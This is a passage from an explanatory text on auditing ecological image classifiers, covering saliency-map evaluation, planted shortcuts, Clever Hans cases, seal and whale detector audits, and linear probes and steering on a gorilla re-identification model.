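A score of 1 means the orders match, 0 means they are reversed, and 0.5 means they are unrelated. Suppose the true order is beak, tail, wings, eyes, feet. A map that swaps the beak and the tail has a ρ of 0.9 and scores 0.95. A map that correctly puts the beak first but reverses the other four has a ρ of 0 and scores only 0.5. The measure tests the whole order, which is more than an auditor needs if the question is only whether the beak matters most.

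Across 24 combinations of classifier and explanation method, every method was weak on correctness. The maps were fairly good at showing which parts mattered but unreliable about how much. Their ability to find the right parts is some of the best evidence for saliency maps, since that is often enough to suggest what to test next.

Of the methods that work with every network tested, Integrated Gradients did best on average, although it did poorly on ROAR, a test that retrains the classifier and works on single pixels. Grad-CAM did better with convolutional networks than with a vision transformer, and it tended to miss small parts. The methods' ranking also changed between networks, so a good result on one classifier does not show that a method will do well on another.

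The birds are cartoon-like, and the answer key, which is made by removing one part at a time, is based on the assumption that the parts contribute separately. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify the species, the key lists both as unimportant, just as occlusion does with two visible wing bars. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and recommend testing on natural images as well.

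### Planting a shortcut

The auditor can also plant a shortcut in real photographs, for example by adding a grey dot that covers 1% of the image to most of the training photographs of one warbler species, then training a classifier. To confirm that the classifier uses the dot, the auditor adds it to photographs of the other species and checks that the predicted names change. The auditor then computes saliency maps and counts how many have their highest point on the dot, compared with the roughly 1 in 100 expected by chance.

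The test also needs a second classifier, trained on photographs in which the dot appears equally often with both species. If 70 of 100 maps mark the dot for the first classifier and 5 do for the second, the maps are informative. If the figures are 70 and 60, the maps mostly mark the dot because it is conspicuous.

This test is easier than a real audit because the auditor knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who did not know what they were. They found saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation ineffective for this purpose. The explanations did especially badly with cues that are hard to see as separate objects, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps also gave false alarms, suggesting a classifier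 used a shortcut when it did not.

Some bird species are mostly photographed with long lenses, which blur the background, so a classifier could realistically learn to identify those species by the blur. If a saliency map highlights the background of such a photograph, the classifier could be using the blur, the reeds or the colour of the water. An auditor who has not thought of blur will probably conclude that it uses the reeds.

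*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective after all. It judges an explanation method by whether its output differs between models with and without a shortcut. This fairly tests whether the maps contain information about the shortcut, but it is less useful for auditing a single finished classifier. The auditor has no shortcut-free version to compare it with, and would still have to work out what any difference meant.

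### A mathematical limit

Some of these failures follow from the mathematics of the methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when one model's output is the sum of two others', that model's attributions are the sums of theirs. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

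The other assumption is that the model belongs to a moderately rich class, which roughly means that models in the class can behave differently near the photograph and still give the same attributions. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

An example with a single input shows the difficulty. Let x again measure how conspicuous the wing bar is, with 0 as the baseline and 2 in the photograph. Here are three possible models, each with an output of 0 at the baseline and 1 at the photograph:

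| Model | Output between x = 0 and x = 2 | Effect of a slightly fainter bar | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises to 1 at x = 1, then stays level | None | 1 |
| 2 | Rises steadily to 1 | Output falls | 1 |
| 3 | Rises to 2 at x = 1, then falls to 1 | Output rises | 1 |

Completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in all three cases, so the auditor cannot use it to predict what effect a fainter bar would have. With many inputs, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that a similar problem remains. They cover three common uses of attributions: describing how a model responds to small changes, identifying shortcuts, and finding a change to the input that would produce a different output.

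The theorem shows only that these methods can fail on some networks. On FunnyBirds, for example, Integrated Gradients produced maps that carried real information about which parts mattered. But completeness and linearity do not guarantee such a result, so the auditor needs evidence from the particular classifier and task. The theorem does not apply to input gradients, occlusion or Grad-CAM, which are not complete, but this does not prove that they work.

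Bilodeau and colleagues note that once the question is specific, simply running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can do better than many complicated attribution methods. To learn how the classifier responds to the wing bar, the auditor can make 11 versions of the photograph, with x going from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2, and plot the scores. The three models in the table would produce three different curves. This takes 11 runs, fewer than Integrated Gradients usually needs, but the auditor must already suspect the wing bar and be able to edit it convincingly. A saliency map can still help the auditor choose what to edit.

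A saliency map that is faithful to one model may also stop being faithful when the model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, and verifies with the proof assistant Lean, that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order) all at once. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use the features differently. In the warbler example, the habitat rule and the wing-bar rule are both right 90% of the time, so two rounds of training on the same photographs might produce one classifier that relies more on habitat and another that relies more on the wing. A ranking that is faithful to both has to change from one to the other, so it can't be stable. iNaturalist releases a new model every month or two, so a map that passed every check on one version may be wrong about the next.

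## Auditing a model with maps from many images

Each saliency map covers a single photograph, so even a faithful one shows little about how a classifier behaves across a whole survey. A shortcut that affects only some photographs is easy to miss. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier of everyday objects that recognised many horses by a source tag in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag.

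If an auditor picks three horse photographs at random, there is a 51% chance that none has the tag (0.8³). The auditor needs 14 photographs for a 95% chance of including at least one with the tag, and 59 for a cue present in only 5% of photographs. An auditor who picks the clearest or most attractive maps may need many more.

People can also look at a shortcut without noticing it. The researchers inspected maps for all 20 classes in the same collection and missed that a neural network was using the borders of aeroplane pictures. Software had padded the pictures to make them square, and around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers found the shortcut only when a program compared the maps with one another.

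### Choosing the photographs

Bent and colleagues recommend summarising maps separately for correct and wrong predictions, and for each species and site. They also suggest grouping camera-trap images by season, time of day, vegetation and snow cover, and aerial photographs by altitude, glare and sea state. An average over all images could hide the fact that a model relies on the animal by day and on the scenery at night.

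The auditor should draw photographs at random within each group before computing any maps, and take only one from each burst of near-identical frames. Wrong predictions should be sampled separately, because if the classifier is 90% accurate, 200 random photographs would include only about 20 of them. For each wrong prediction, a map of the difference between the two class scores shows which parts of the photograph favoured the wrong species over the right one.

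An auditor who samples equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions needs to weight the two groups by their shares of the whole survey before reporting an overall figure. Suppose 90% of the survey's predictions are correct, and the background holds on average 40% of the map weight in a sample of 100 correct predictions and 70% in a sample of 100 wrong ones. The plain average is 55%, but the figure for the whole survey is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 70% = 43%.

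### Correcting for the organism's size

The simplest measure is the share of a map's positive weight that falls inside the organism's outline:

S = (sum of map values inside the outline) / (sum of map values in the whole image)

The background share is 1 − S. Neither figure means much without the organism's size, because a map that spreads its weight evenly over the image puts 60% of it on an animal that fills 60% of the frame. Dividing by a, the fraction of the frame that the animal fills, corrects for this:

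concentration = S / a

An even map has a concentration of 1, so the figure can be read as a multiple of chance.

| Animal's share of the frame | Map weight on the animal | Concentration | Highest possible concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 1.17 | 1.67 |
| 5% | 30% | 6 | 20 |

The first map has a larger share of its weight on the animal than the second, but is barely concentrated there. The second is strongly concentrated on the animal even though most of its weight is on the background.

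Concentration has a ceiling of 1/a, which makes it awkward for comparing large animals with small ones. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, use a ratio that avoids the ceiling. It divides the average weight of a pixel outside the object by the average weight of a pixel inside it:

μ = [(1 − S) / (1 − a)] / [S / a]

Whatever the animal's size, μ is 1 for an even map and 0 for a map entirely on the animal. For the two maps in the table, μ is 0.64 and 0.12.

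Bach and colleagues calculated this ratio for the horse classifier, an older type called a Fisher vector model, and for a neural network. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precisions of 80.5% and 81.6%. But the older model generally had higher ratios, especially for boats and aeroplanes, which usually appear with water or sky. They used rectangular boxes to separate the inside of each object from the outside, and note that a box around a slanting aeroplane also contains a lot of sky. An outline from segmentation software is better than a box if somebody checks it.

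Even with the size correction, several things can mislead an auditor:

- **Position.** Photographers tend to centre their subjects, so a map that always highlights the middle of the frame will score well. The auditor can measure this by pairing each map with the outline from a different photograph. If the true pairs have an average concentration of 2.4 and the shuffled pairs 2.0, much of the apparent focus comes from position.
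- **Coarse grids.** An animal that fills 5% of the frame covers only about ten cells of a 14 by 14 grid, so even a well-aimed map spills onto the background.
- **Extreme pixels.** *Restricting the Flow* (2020) found that a few pixels with extreme scores could dominate the share inside a box. It instead counts how many of the n highest-scoring pixels fall inside a box of n pixels.
- **Maps with no positive values.** The share is then undefined. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) sets it to zero, but an audit should count such maps separately, since they do not show that the model used the background.

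An example with 100 pixels shows the effect of an extreme score. The animal covers ten pixels, one of which scores 90 while the other nine score 0. Each of the 90 background pixels scores 1. Half the weight is on the animal, so the concentration is 5. But only one of the ten highest-scoring pixels is on the animal, the number expected by chance.

### Birds learned from captions and from labels

The background share is easier to interpret when two models classify the same photographs, because the organisms are then the same size for both. Kibria and Lafond used this measure to find out whether learning from descriptions changes which parts of a photograph a bird classifier relies on.

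One copy of a vision transformer first learned the species labels in CUB-200, while a second copy learned to caption the same photographs with the help of a language model whose weights stayed mostly fixed. The captions described the birds' visible traits but left out the species and the background. Both copies then received the same further training on species labels. The copy trained only on labels reached 85.7% accuracy, and the one that began with captions reached 84.7%.

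CUB-200 also marks 15 body parts, such as the beak, crown and tail. Kibria and Lafond calculated a "keypoint emphasis ratio" by dividing the average map weight in small circles around these parts by the average weight on the rest of the bird. If those averages are 0.6 and 0.5, the ratio is 1.2.

| Measure | Type of map | Labels only | Captions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background share | Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.685 | 0.614 |
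| Background share | Attention rollout | 0.612 | 0.564 |
| Keypoint emphasis | Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.134 | 1.225 |
| Keypoint emphasis | Attention rollout | 1.102 | 1.113 |

Captions moved the maps towards the birds and, to a lesser extent, towards the marked parts. The keypoint ratio compares averages per pixel, so it already accounts for area. But it combines all 15 parts, so more weight on the legs can raise it as much as more weight on the beak. An auditor interested in one field mark should calculate the ratio for that part alone.

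The background shares are not corrected for size, which hardly affects the comparison but makes each figure hard to judge alone. If the birds filled a quarter of the frame on average, an even map would have a background share of 0.75, and the figures of 0.685 and 0.614 would correspond to concentrations of about 1.3 and 1.5.

The background share also fell when Kibria and Lafond repeated the experiment with photographs of cats and dogs, from 0.528 to 0.479 with gradient-weighted rollout. The captions for those photographs described the scene as well as the pet, so the lack of background in the bird captions probably does not fully explain the fall. With a larger network trained on the birds, the share again fell clearly under gradient-weighted rollout, from 0.653 to 0.594, but hardly at all under plain rollout, from 0.687 to 0.680.

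Kibria and Lafond conclude that the caption-trained model relies less on the background, but the maps are only weak evidence for this. The caption-trained model had better deletion scores, but it also lost more confidence when the masking began with the least important patches, so it may just be more sensitive to any masking. Swapping the backgrounds would test the conclusion directly. Kibria and Lafond leave open whether the caption-trained model would perform better in unfamiliar conditions.

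### Finding the unusual maps

Once every map has a concentration, the auditor can sort the maps by it and ask experts to look at the extremes. Correct predictions with little weight on the organism are particularly interesting, because they count as successes in accuracy figures. It helps to mix in some ordinary maps and not tell the experts which predictions were right, since people easily find fault with a map once they know the prediction was wrong.

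"Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods" proposes sorting the maps by how much of their weight falls in the right place, dividing them into percentile bands, and averaging the maps in each band. Readers then see typical good, middling and bad maps instead of a few that the researchers selected.

Averaging works best for cues that stay in one place. When Bach and colleagues averaged the older classifier's maps over a random sample of horse photographs, the corner with the tag stood out. In the average map for boats, most of the weight was near the bottom of the picture, where the water usually is. The method suits a fixed camera trap, because a log or path appears at the same position in every frame. Reeds that appear on different sides of a bird in different photographs would blur into the rest of the average.

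A program can instead group maps that resemble each other. Lapuschkin and colleagues call their version Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It computes a map for each image in a class and clusters the maps, so that a person has to examine only a few from each cluster. For the horse classifier it found four clusters:

- a horse and rider
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding
- the source tag in upright pictures
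- the source tag in wide pictures

This was also the method that revealed the aeroplane padding.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy with little data and very few examples that broke the link between the shortcut and the label. SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size. Both problems are likely in a field audit, because habitat is a more complicated cue than a tag, and birds outside their usual habitat may make up a tiny fraction of the photographs. Clustering can therefore supplement groups based on site, season and light, but it should not replace them.

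### From where to what

When a map looks unusual, the auditor needs a perturbation test to check the suspicion it raises. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse photographs, and the older classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened considerably. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, and the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Together, these edits are much stronger evidence than the maps because they show that the tag itself changed the output. The neural network's output also changed strongly when the researchers changed how the software padded the aeroplane pictures.

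A tag is easy to identify once the map highlights it. In field photographs, the highlighted place usually has many properties, and an auditor may too readily choose the most obvious one. For example, if the Grad-CAM maps for a plant classifier repeatedly highlight white flowers, pale leaves and bright patches of background, the auditor might conclude that the classifier is biased towards light colours and will do badly in shade.

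The maps alone do not show that the classifier relies on paleness. Pale areas may take up much of the picture. If they cover 40% of the pixels and receive 50% of the weight, their concentration is only 1.25. Where the pale areas are flowers, they also differ from leaves in shape and texture, and photographers usually focus on them. Botanists too rely heavily on flowers, so a classifier that does the same may be using good field marks that happen to be white.

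The auditor has to alter the brightness to test whether the classifier relies on light colours. One set of edits darkens the petals and lightens the leaves without changing their shapes. Another distorts the petals' outlines but keeps their brightness the same. If the probability of the species falls from 0.80 to 0.77 with the first set and to 0.35 with the second, the classifier depends mainly on petal shape.

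Converting the photographs to greyscale removes the hue but leaves pale petals pale, so it cannot replace a test that alters the brightness. Without that test, an auditor can report that the maps fall on pale areas but has no basis for predicting what the classifier will do in shade. The saliency method itself might even produce the pattern, and the auditor can check for this by randomising the classifier's weights.

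### An audit of a seal detector

*On Thin Ice* applied several of these steps to a model that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. The model is a detector, which draws a box around each animal and gives the box a confidence score. The dataset had 1,974 images, 76 of them for testing. On those 76, the detector's average precision was 0.98 when a correct box had to overlap the annotated one by at least 50%.

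The researchers measured how much of each map fell inside the annotated boxes, counting only pixels with medium or high values. They also counted how often a map's highest-valued pixel was inside a box.

| Method | Share of map inside boxes (mean ± spread) | Highest point inside box |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 68% ± 25% | 125 of 132 |
| HiResCAM | 59% ± 31% | 92 of 132 |
| LIME | 49% ± 30% | 122 of 132 |

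The researchers did not correct these shares for the size of the boxes. A correction would probably strengthen their case, because seals look small from a drone. If the boxes covered 2% of an image, a share of 68% would be 34 times the share expected by chance. The wide spread suggests that some images had much lower shares, but they give no breakdown by flight, light or type of ice that might explain which images did.

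The LIME figures require more caution because the researchers adapted LIME to give more weight to regions near a detected seal and to suppress distant ones. This makes the maps tidier, but it also prevents them from showing whether the detector ignores the background.

Next, the researchers altered small regions in and around each seal until the detector's confidence fell below 0.5 or the search reached its limit. Filling the regions with a constant colour suppressed 97% of detections, random noise suppressed 80%, and blurring suppressed 21%. The researchers concluded that the detector relies mainly on intact body contours. The results would also fit a detector that looks for dark patches of about the right size and shape, because a blurred seal is still such a patch.

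The test shows that the detector depends on something in or near the box. Altering patches of the same size elsewhere would have shown how much of the effect was specific to the seal. The test also does not check the heatmaps, because the search chose regions by their effect on the score rather than their weight in a map.

The researchers reported a 100% success rate for a separate experiment with black patches, but they counted only the 40 of 76 images in which the procedure succeeded. The rate across all the images is 53%. The researchers took the result as evidence that colour matters little to the detector, but a black patch also hides a seal's texture and markings, so the experiment cannot separate their effects from that of colour. Recolouring the seal while keeping its texture would be a better test.

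The audit was more useful for studying mistakes. The false detections included four dark shapes at the edges of images, one in open water, and several patches of black ice. One apparent mistake was a real seal that the annotators had missed. In the black-ice example shown, all three methods highlighted the ice.

The training data may help explain these errors. The researchers had removed photographs with no seals on floating ice, so the detector probably saw less empty ice than it would in a real survey. If the test images came from the same reduced collection, testing would also underestimate the number of false alarms. Consecutive photographs in the recent surveys overlapped by 65–70%, and the researchers do not report keeping overlapping photographs in the same set, so some test images may show the same ice or seals as the training images.

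*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* tested a second detector with more realistic edits. When the researchers replaced the seals with generated ice or water, the detector found nothing in 36 of 44 images. They also tried to replace the seals with boats, which produced a convincing boat in 20 of the images. The detector labelled the boat as a seal in 10 of those. This is good evidence that the detector responds to features that boats and seals share.

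Some of these results depended on small details of the edit. In one case, one replacement led to no detection, while a similar-looking one led to a detection with a confidence of 0.45. An auditor should therefore generate several versions of each edit and report how often the result changes.

Both studies suggest adding the confusing objects to the training data, but neither reports retraining a detector to see whether this helps.

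### Should such audits be standard?

Bent and colleagues argue that explanation methods should become a standard part of validating ecological models. They reason that conservation decisions increasingly depend on these models, and that a good accuracy score can hide a model's reliance on habitat, shadows or quirks of the camera. People who act on the results therefore need to know why a model is accurate as well as how accurate it is. They want explanations to supplement tests at other sites, estimates of uncertainty and expert review.

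They support this with two case studies. The first uses the seal photographs and both types of detector. For one correctly detected seal, the maps are strongest on the lower body, where the rear flippers begin. For one false detection, they highlight a patch of dark ice that curves like a seal's body. Bent and colleagues suggest collecting more images of dark ice or creating them artificially.

The second case study concerns a model that outlines the bodies and pectoral fins of minke, blue and humpback whales in drone photographs. It uses LIME maps of four images:

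- In a picture of two whales, most of the weight is on the whales, but some is on disturbed water around one of them.
- A submerged whale that the model missed receives little weight.
- An object at the edge of the frame receives weight and causes a false detection.
- A boat receives almost no weight, and the model correctly outlines only the whale.

These examples give an auditor good ideas for tests, such as removing the disturbed water or moving a whale towards the edge of the frame. They do not show how common any of the problems are. The same paper explains why researchers should combine maps from many images and compare them across conditions, but its case studies rely on individual images and give no overall figures. As with the seals, Bent and colleagues recommend improvements but do not report retraining a model.

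It is also unclear how much the heatmaps added. The detector had already drawn a box around the dark ice, so anyone reviewing the false detections would have found the problem without a map. The map suggested that the curve of the ice was responsible, but nobody tested this by changing the curve. Heatmaps are more useful when the prediction is correct, as with the tagged horses, because there is no error to review.

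The argument for routine audits is therefore stronger than these two case studies alone suggest. The horse and aeroplane examples show that maps from many images can reveal shortcuts that accuracy figures miss, and that simple edits can confirm them. This is a good reason to make using both methods standard, although a few heatmaps in an appendix would technically meet such a requirement and reveal very little.

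There is less evidence that audits lead to better field models. Repairing a model is difficult even when the shortcut is known. Delzer and Bender compared several methods and had the most consistent success with one that adds altered copies of images to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the label. But they found that a validation set with very few of the rare cases does not reliably show which repaired model is best. An audit of a bird classifier would need to set aside enough photographs of birds in unusual habitats to compare repaired models.

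Researchers could fairly easily test directly whether the audit helps improve the seal detector. They could add 200 images of black ice and boats to one copy's training set and 200 randomly chosen images to another's, then count each copy's false alarms and missed seals on flights over a new site. If the first copy did no better, the audit would have explained some of the detector's mistakes without helping to prevent them.

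## Probing what the model represents and testing whether it uses it

An animal's sex or age affects its size, shape and coat all at once, so an auditor can't paint it out of a photograph like a wing bar. The auditor can work on the representation h instead. A linear probe tests whether the property can be read from h. Changing h and running the rest of the network tests whether the output depends on that property. Both tests require access to the network's activations.

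### Two ways to find a direction

Training a linear probe leaves the network's own weights fixed. For a yes-or-no property such as being male, the probe is often a logistic regression:

p(male) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The training program fits the weights w and the constant b to photographs of animals whose sex is known. The weights also define a direction in which moving h raises the probe's score.

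The difference in means gives a direction without any fitting:

t = μ_male − μ_female

Here μ_male is the average of h over photographs of males, and μ_female is the average over photographs of females.

The difference in means and a probe's weights can point in quite different directions. Suppose the photograph's brightness adds the same amount to both entries of h, and the animal's sex affects only the first. If the average h is (1, 0) for males and (−1, 0) for females, the difference in means is (2, 0). A probe could instead use the weights (1, −1), which cancel the effect of brightness.

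| Photograph | h | Score with (2, 0) | Score with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, bright | (4, 3) | 8 | 1 |
| Female, bright | (2, 3) | 4 | −1 |
| Male, dark | (−2, −3) | −4 | 1 |
| Female, dark | (−4, −3) | −8 | −1 |

Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen photograph of a male scores higher than a randomly chosen photograph of a female, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe ranks all four male–female pairs in the table correctly, for an AUROC of 1. The difference in means ranks three correctly, for 0.75, because it scores the bright female above the dark male.

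### Choices that affect a probe's score

An auditor should probe several layers, because a property may be easier to read from some than from others. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) found that a network's classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), Konz, Godfrey and colleagues found the same pattern when probing for snakes, but their probe for places where fine detail gives way to a smooth area worked best in the middle layers. An auditor who tries 12 layers and reports the best score should choose the layer using separate data, because the highest of 12 scores is partly luck.

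How the auditor splits the photographs matters more. If photographs of the same animal appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can predict the animal's sex by identifying the individual, without using features that distinguish males from females in general. The test set should therefore contain only individuals absent from the training set. If sex or species varies with place, the test photographs should also come from sites not used in training.

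In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from a language model's representations. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the probes again. These control labels follow no rule, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They call a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels its selectivity.

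| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real labels but far better at memorising. Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on the model's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

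For animals, the auditor can assign each individual a random sex label and test the probe on new photographs of the same individuals. On held-out individuals, random labels should give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but with few animals a single run may score well above or below that. Repeating the test with many random assignments shows how high a score chance alone can produce.

Regularisation, which penalises large weights, also limits memorisation. Hewitt and Liang found that the right amount of regularisation, or smaller hidden layers, could make complex probes more selective with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off entries during training, did not do so reliably. An auditor should try several strengths of regularisation and report whether the result changes.

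### Information that the model does not use

Even a perfect probe may find information that the model ignores, like the reeds in the three-species example. An even simpler case is a model whose last layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, and which outputs only the first:

f(h) = h₁

If h₂ is 1 for males and −1 for females, a probe with weights (0, 1) identifies sex perfectly, but changing h₂ from 1 to −1, or to 100, has no effect on the classifier's output.

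Something similar happens in real networks. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help. A probe on one such model still identified the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the word representations the models started with. When that type of model started with random word representations instead, probe accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

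Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained BioCLIP 2, the species classifier mentioned earlier, on 214 million images to distinguish species. They found that its representations still separated males from females and young from adults, along directions roughly at right angles to the differences between species. Moving h along such a direction should barely change which species fits best. A probe could therefore detect sex in BioCLIP 2 even if sex has almost no effect on which species the model names.

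Steering tests for this directly. The auditor adds the chosen direction t, scaled to length 1, to the activations in one layer:

h′ = h ± αt

The size of α sets how large the change is, and its sign sets whether the change goes towards male or female. The rest of the network then runs as usual. In the two-unit model, steering along (0, 1) never changes the output, so the auditor learns that the model ignores this direction. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) used probe weights in this way on models that answer questions about traffic scenes. Steering could change the answers to match the altered concept, apparently without disrupting the models otherwise.

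### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) had earlier addressed the same question with gradients, using a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The user collects photographs that show a concept, such as stripes, along with random photographs, and trains a linear classifier to separate the model's activations on the two sets. The classifier's direction v is the concept activation vector. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes a simpler way to compute one, which is to take the difference between the mean activations of the two sets.

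For each photograph of a class k, such as zebra, TCAV calculates how fast the class score z_k changes as the activations move along v:

S = ∇z_k · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which S is positive. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the photograph counts towards the score. It would count the same if S were 40, because only the sign of S matters.

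Even random photographs produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random sets. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one network, dots seemed important for zebras in some layers, but the result failed this test. Among the vectors that passed, stripes always ranked as the most important.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where they had a good idea of the right answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were sometimes wrong, then measured accuracy without captions to see how much each network relied on the picture itself. TCAV scores closely followed these accuracy measurements. When 50 people judged from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

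Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV* that TCAV becomes unstable when a concept has little effect. In the two-unit model, the gradient is (1, 0) and the true sex direction is (0, 1), so S is 0. A direction estimated from photographs will be slightly wrong. If it is (0.01, 1), S is 0.01 for every photograph and the TCAV score is 1. If it is (−0.01, 1), the score is 0. More photographs make the error smaller, but it can still be positive or negative. α-TCAV replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, which would give about 0.5 in both cases.

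The label on a concept vector can also be wrong. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show that a vector labelled "striped" may also encode red, or stripes on one side of the picture. In a skin cancer example, a vector's meaning changed substantially depending on which photographs were used as examples without the concept. They recommend making vectors for several layers, comparing those of related concepts, and checking whether position matters. For a wing bar, an auditor could use pairs of photographs that are identical except that the bar is painted out in one, so that reeds, pose and lighting don't affect the comparison.

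### Sex and age in a gorilla model

Classifiers have a score for each class, which TCAV requires, but many re-identification models do not. Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, used probes and steering to study a model that re-identifies western lowland gorillas. It is a version of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision transformer, with further training (fine-tuning) on groups of three photographs, two of one gorilla and one of another. The training loss is

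L = max(0, d_same − d_different + m)

where d_same is the distance between the representations of the two photographs of the same gorilla, d_different is the distance from one of them to the photograph of the other gorilla, and m is a margin. The loss is zero once the other gorilla is farther away by at least m. Nothing in this training mentions sex or age.

The dataset has 45,232 cropped photographs of 132 gorillas, with identity, age and sex labels from primatologists. On gorillas absent from both fine-tuning and the probe's training, the best AUROC was 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for age (adult or not). Averaging the scores over each gorilla's photographs raised the AUROC to as much as 0.97.

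On the training photographs the AUROC was 1.00, so a random split by photograph would probably have given an inflated result. Regularisation changed the AUROC by only 0.008 on average in the second half of the network. A probe trained on just one photograph of each of the 46 training adults still separated the sexes well in the middle and later layers. The difference in means did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.77 for sex, perhaps because other properties interfered, as brightness did in the example.

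The sex probe covered only adults, because younger gorillas lack reliable signs of sex, and its many test photographs showed only 21 animals. This is good evidence that the direction applies beyond the training animals, but a few unusual gorillas could change the result noticeably.

When Nolting and colleagues scored each gorilla with a probe trained on all the others, the scores formed a continuum, with most silverbacks (mature males) at one end, most adult females at the other, and blackbacks (maturing males) mainly in between. People also find blackbacks hard to tell from adult females, so the probe's direction probably reflects visible differences that develop with age.

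Nolting and colleagues also tested a probe that predicts sex on 30 of the jaguars from Rueda-Toicen and colleagues' study, holding out one animal at a time. The best AUROC was 0.864. The background helps identify individual jaguars in these photographs, so an auditor should confirm such a result on cutouts of the animals.

### Steering gorillas towards the opposite sex

For the steering test, Nolting and colleagues put 80% of each gorilla's photographs in a gallery and used the rest as queries. For each query, they removed that gorilla's photographs from the gallery, found the five photographs most similar to the query, and took the gorilla that appeared most often among them. They then steered the query's activations towards the opposite sex and searched again.

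24% of queries switched from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex when α was 16. Random directions of the same length produced this switch in under 4% of queries. The result was nearly the same whether the search used 1, 5, 10 or 20 neighbours.

A large enough change to the activations can break the model, so Nolting and colleagues checked whether steered photographs stayed within the normal range of the final representation. They measured the distance from each gallery photograph to its nearest neighbour and set the limit at the 99th percentile of these distances. Less than 1% of queries exceeded the limit at α = 16, but nearly all did at α = 64.

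Steering worked less well for age, although the age probe was almost as accurate as the sex probe. Predictions changed substantially only after steering had pushed many queries out of the normal range. Nolting and colleagues found that gorillas of the same age class formed tighter clusters, so moving a query out of its cluster often moved it out of the normal range.

The experiment shows that the sex direction affects which other gorilla the model ranks as most similar, but it shows less about how the model recognises a gorilla already in the gallery. Nolting and colleagues removed the query gorilla's own photographs from the gallery because those photographs cluster so tightly that steering would otherwise have been impossible. In normal use they are present, so the sex direction may rarely change the answer. It could matter more for a gorilla that is new to the gallery, which the model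 might misidentify as a known animal of the same sex.

Random directions are also a fairly weak control. With 768 activations, a random direction will probably mix many properties and change none of them much. A stricter control would be to train a probe on randomly assigned sexes and steer along its direction, since that probe would still separate real groups of gorillas. If that switched 20% of queries, the 24% would be much weaker evidence that the model uses sex.

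### What fine-tuning changed

Probes on the original DINOv3, before any gorilla training, identified sex about as well as probes on the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning therefore changed the sex direction but did not create it. The cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned directions was about 0.95 in the first layer and fell to 0.25 in the last.

Two different directions can sometimes separate the same animals, so a low cosine similarity alone does not show that the information has moved. Nolting and colleagues therefore applied each model's probes to the other model's activations. The probes transferred well through most of the network but did worse near the output. Fine-tuning seems to have left the representation of sex in the earlier layers largely intact and reorganised the layers that matter most for matching individuals.

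A probe trained on one version of a model may fail on the next, even if the new version represents the property just as well. An auditor comparing versions should therefore retrain the probe before concluding that the new version no longer represents the property.

### Tracing a probe's direction to its photographs

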